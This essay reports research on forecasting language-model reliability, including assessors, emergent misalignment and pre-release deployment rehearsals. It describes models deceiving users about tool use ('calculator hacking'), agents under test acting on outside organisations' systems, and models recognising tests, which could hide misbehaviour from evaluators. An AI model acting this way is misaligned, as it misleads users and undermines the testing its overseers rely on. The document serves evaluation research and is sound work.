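A hypothetical older model gets 40 of 100 questions right, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one gets 60 right, avoids 2 and gets 38 wrong. The newer model is more accurate but worse at recognising questions it can't answer. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 95% of the time (38 of 40), compared with 33% (20 of 60) for the older model. GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question, and models did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues think developers may have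 caused this by penalising answers that sounded uncertain.

Human checking did not make up for these errors. In a separate study, participants often judged a model's wrong answers to be correct. They were reliable only on easy additions and on many of the anagrams, whose answers can be checked by comparing letters. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might catch more errors in their own fields.

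Many current systems reason at length before answering or use tools such as a calculator, but none of the 32 models did. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's first reasoning models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problems persisted, but not how common they were.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that, on instructions about the number of words in a reply, GPT-5 scored 96% for ordinary accuracy but 88% on a stricter measure of reliability. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, fell from 83% to 40%, so the gap between the two models grew from 13 percentage points to 48. Strong models have evidently become more reliable, but a user who sees only the ordinary scores can't tell how reliable a particular model is.

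*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested whether models can predict their own success on programming tasks, and found that all of them were overconfident. The researchers asked models for their chance of success on each of 1,140 tasks before they tried it. Extended reasoning was turned off so that a model could not solve the task before giving its estimate. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

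### Forecasting success question by question

Researchers can also train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict whether a given model will answer a given question correctly. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built assessors for 15 models using ratings of what each question demands.

The researchers first wrote 18 rating scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much time it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with examples for every level. A story about someone who looks for a marble where she left it, not knowing somebody has moved it, might rate 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for working with quantities. A separate number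 measures how hard the answer is to guess, since guessing is easier on multiple-choice questions.

The researchers then had GPT-4o give 19 numerical ratings to each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The researchers then ran each of the 15 models on all the questions and recorded which answers were right.

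Finally, they trained an assessor for each model on the 19 numbers and the recorded results. The assessor was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. One tree might check whether the question rates above 3 for logical reasoning, then whether it rates above 2 for knowledge of science, and then give a probability of success. To forecast the result on a new question, GPT-4o rates the question and the assessor turns the ratings into a probability, so the model being assessed does not have to answer it.

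The researchers compared this assessor with two that worked from the question's text. One was a language model that they trained further to predict success, and the other used numerical representations of the question's words. The table shows the chance that an assessor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

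| Questions | Demand ratings | Language model | Word representations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

An assessor is also a learned system, so it can fail on unfamiliar questions, as can the model whose success it predicts. On new benchmarks, the assessor based on word representations did slightly worse than random guessing. It had presumably learned which words went with success in its training benchmarks, and those associations did not hold in the new ones. A rating such as "needs a lot of logical reasoning" means much the same in any benchmark, which may be why the assessor based on demand ratings did better.

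A fall from 0.84 to 0.75 matters in practice. If the assessor's forecasts for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a user who wants to catch 80% of the wrong answers would also have to hold back about 29% of the right answers for checking at 0.84, and about 46% at 0.75.

The forecasts were well calibrated, though. The forecast probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Calibration alone is not enough to find errors, because a forecaster can be well calibrated while giving every question the same probability.

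Forecasts for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, worsened the most on new benchmarks. Their score fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while the score of forecasts for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the collection had few questions too hard for o1, so the assessor had few examples from which to learn where o1 fails. Current models are much stronger than o1, so assessors for them would need harder questions and probably higher levels on the scales. The researchers also expect that a more varied collection would make forecasts on new benchmarks as good as those on familiar ones, but they have not shown this.

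*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested how well models could estimate probabilities about individual cases. Performance varied greatly even between tasks that used the same dataset, and a model that predicted some facts about people well often did badly on another. The study concludes that users need to test a model on the specific prediction they want, because success in the same subject area is not enough. A model's rating of its own skill at a task was a comparatively unreliable guide to its performance.

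Some aspects of behaviour may become easier to predict as models improve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used a model's responses to infer how likely it took something to be, then predicted its decisions from that probability. Weaker models' decisions were only loosely related to the inferred probability, while stronger models came closer to acting whenever it passed a threshold. The method also worked for types of instruction and subjects it had not been trained on, though considerably less well for weaker models. Someone who knows a stronger model's estimate can therefore predict what it will do, but the estimate itself may be wrong.

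### A narrow lesson with wide effects

An assessor learns from the past results of one version of a model, and further training can change the model in ways those results do not cover. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) took well-behaved models and trained them further on replies containing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code and also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

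Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the training examples presented as educational. Neither produced the effect, so further training on code, even code with security flaws, was not enough to cause it. The effect apparently depended on the setting in which the model supplied the flawed code.

One possible explanation is that the training examples fitted two lessons, "write insecure code" and "act against the user's interests". The training of the agents that ran past the coin was ambiguous in the same way. If the code is teaching material, supplying it helps the user, so the examples no longer fit the second lesson. The comparison is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

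A developer who tested such a model only on programming would have seen the insecure code but missed the other effects. Forecasting whether the model would answer correctly would not have helped either, because a harmful reply to an open-ended question is not an error of arithmetic or knowledge. Now that researchers know about the effect, developers can check for it by asking the model general questions after any narrow training. Foreseeing similar side effects that nobody has discovered yet is harder.

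### Rehearsing a release

Developers can look for unexpected behaviour before releasing a model by simulating its deployment, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did at OpenAI (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They took a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model wrote the next reply. Another model checked the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about using a tool, and a separate audit looked for new kinds. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in the simulation.

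They tried this on models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they settled their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the real rates. For earlier models, they compared predictions with real rates in retrospect.

Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the rehearsals correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, covers only some of these misbehaviours. On those, it was right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance, while the rehearsals were right 92% of the time.

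The simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the rehearsal came closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours and was no better overall. Among the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the rehearsal came closer for 8, but among the other 9 it came closer for only 3. A rehearsal is therefore most useful when the new model behaves differently from the old one, which a developer can't know for certain until after the release.

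The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. The rate predicted from the rehearsal was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The largest errors came mainly from technical differences between the rehearsal and the real service, although the researchers had expected trouble from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The simulations of Ariane 5's flight had a similar weakness, because they used software stand-ins for the units that later failed.

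An audit of a rehearsal would also have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is encouraging because nobody had to think of the problem beforehand. But calculator hacking is a single, fairly common misbehaviour, and the researchers knew about it when they ran the audit. OpenAI was also assessing its own method, and the study leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and several other kinds of use.

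Outsiders can't repeat the method with private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The rates predicted from WildChat were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but they identified the safer of two similar models only 64% of the time.

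### Rehearsals for agents

Agents are harder to test before release than chatbots because they act on things outside the conversation. An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, such as editing files or sending requests over a network, and each result affects what it does next. If developers connect an unreleased agent to real systems, the test can cause the damage it was meant to predict. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had acted on the systems of outside organisations.

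The alternative is to simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues had a language model make up each tool's response. They tested this on programming tasks from OpenAI employees by showing a second model a real record and a simulated one and asking which was real. At first, this model chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the program's files, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

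This result is impressive, but the researchers had adjusted the simulator over several rounds to get past this judge, which was based on the same model as the simulator. A different judge might detect differences that this one missed. A simulated record can also look realistic but misrepresent what the real system would have done.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simpler rehearsal for customer-service agents. The developers could run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and they caught faulty tool calls before these reached any customers. But tools that would have changed a customer's records instead returned made-up responses in the right format, so the rehearsal could not show how the agent's actions would affect real records or how the agent would cope with a slow system. *Screen Before You Serve* recommends using such rehearsals to screen out bad versions, then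 testing with real customers.

### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, which is doubtful if the model can tell the difference. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution".

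Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations that it takes to be real, but never when it believes it is in a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.01% of them. In real use, if it mistakes about 5% of conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about 0.95%, which is 95 times the rate in tests. Running more tests would only measure the 0.01% rate more precisely. Airline pilots likewise handled emergencies better when they knew which exercise was coming.

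A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. GPT-5.2 made its classifications in answer to a direct question about a finished record, and it may not have considered whether it was being tested while doing the original work. The researchers therefore also examined its reasoning during the tests. In tests for misbehaviour such as scheming, the reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 1.2–26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. According to an automated check, such thoughts also affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in the rehearsals. This check can only find what the model writes down, and future models may reveal less of their reasoning.

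Rehearsals based on real conversations contain few of the usual clues that they are tests, so the model is less likely to recognise them, though it still can. On all three of the study's measures of test awareness, the rate in rehearsals was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

However, rehearsals are poor at finding rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a rehearsal with a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one. A service that handles 100 million conversations would have about ten such failures. Old conversations may also contain nothing that would trigger failures linked to the new model's added abilities. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests designed to provoke rare failures, but GPT-5.2 identified purpose-built tests as tests almost every time.
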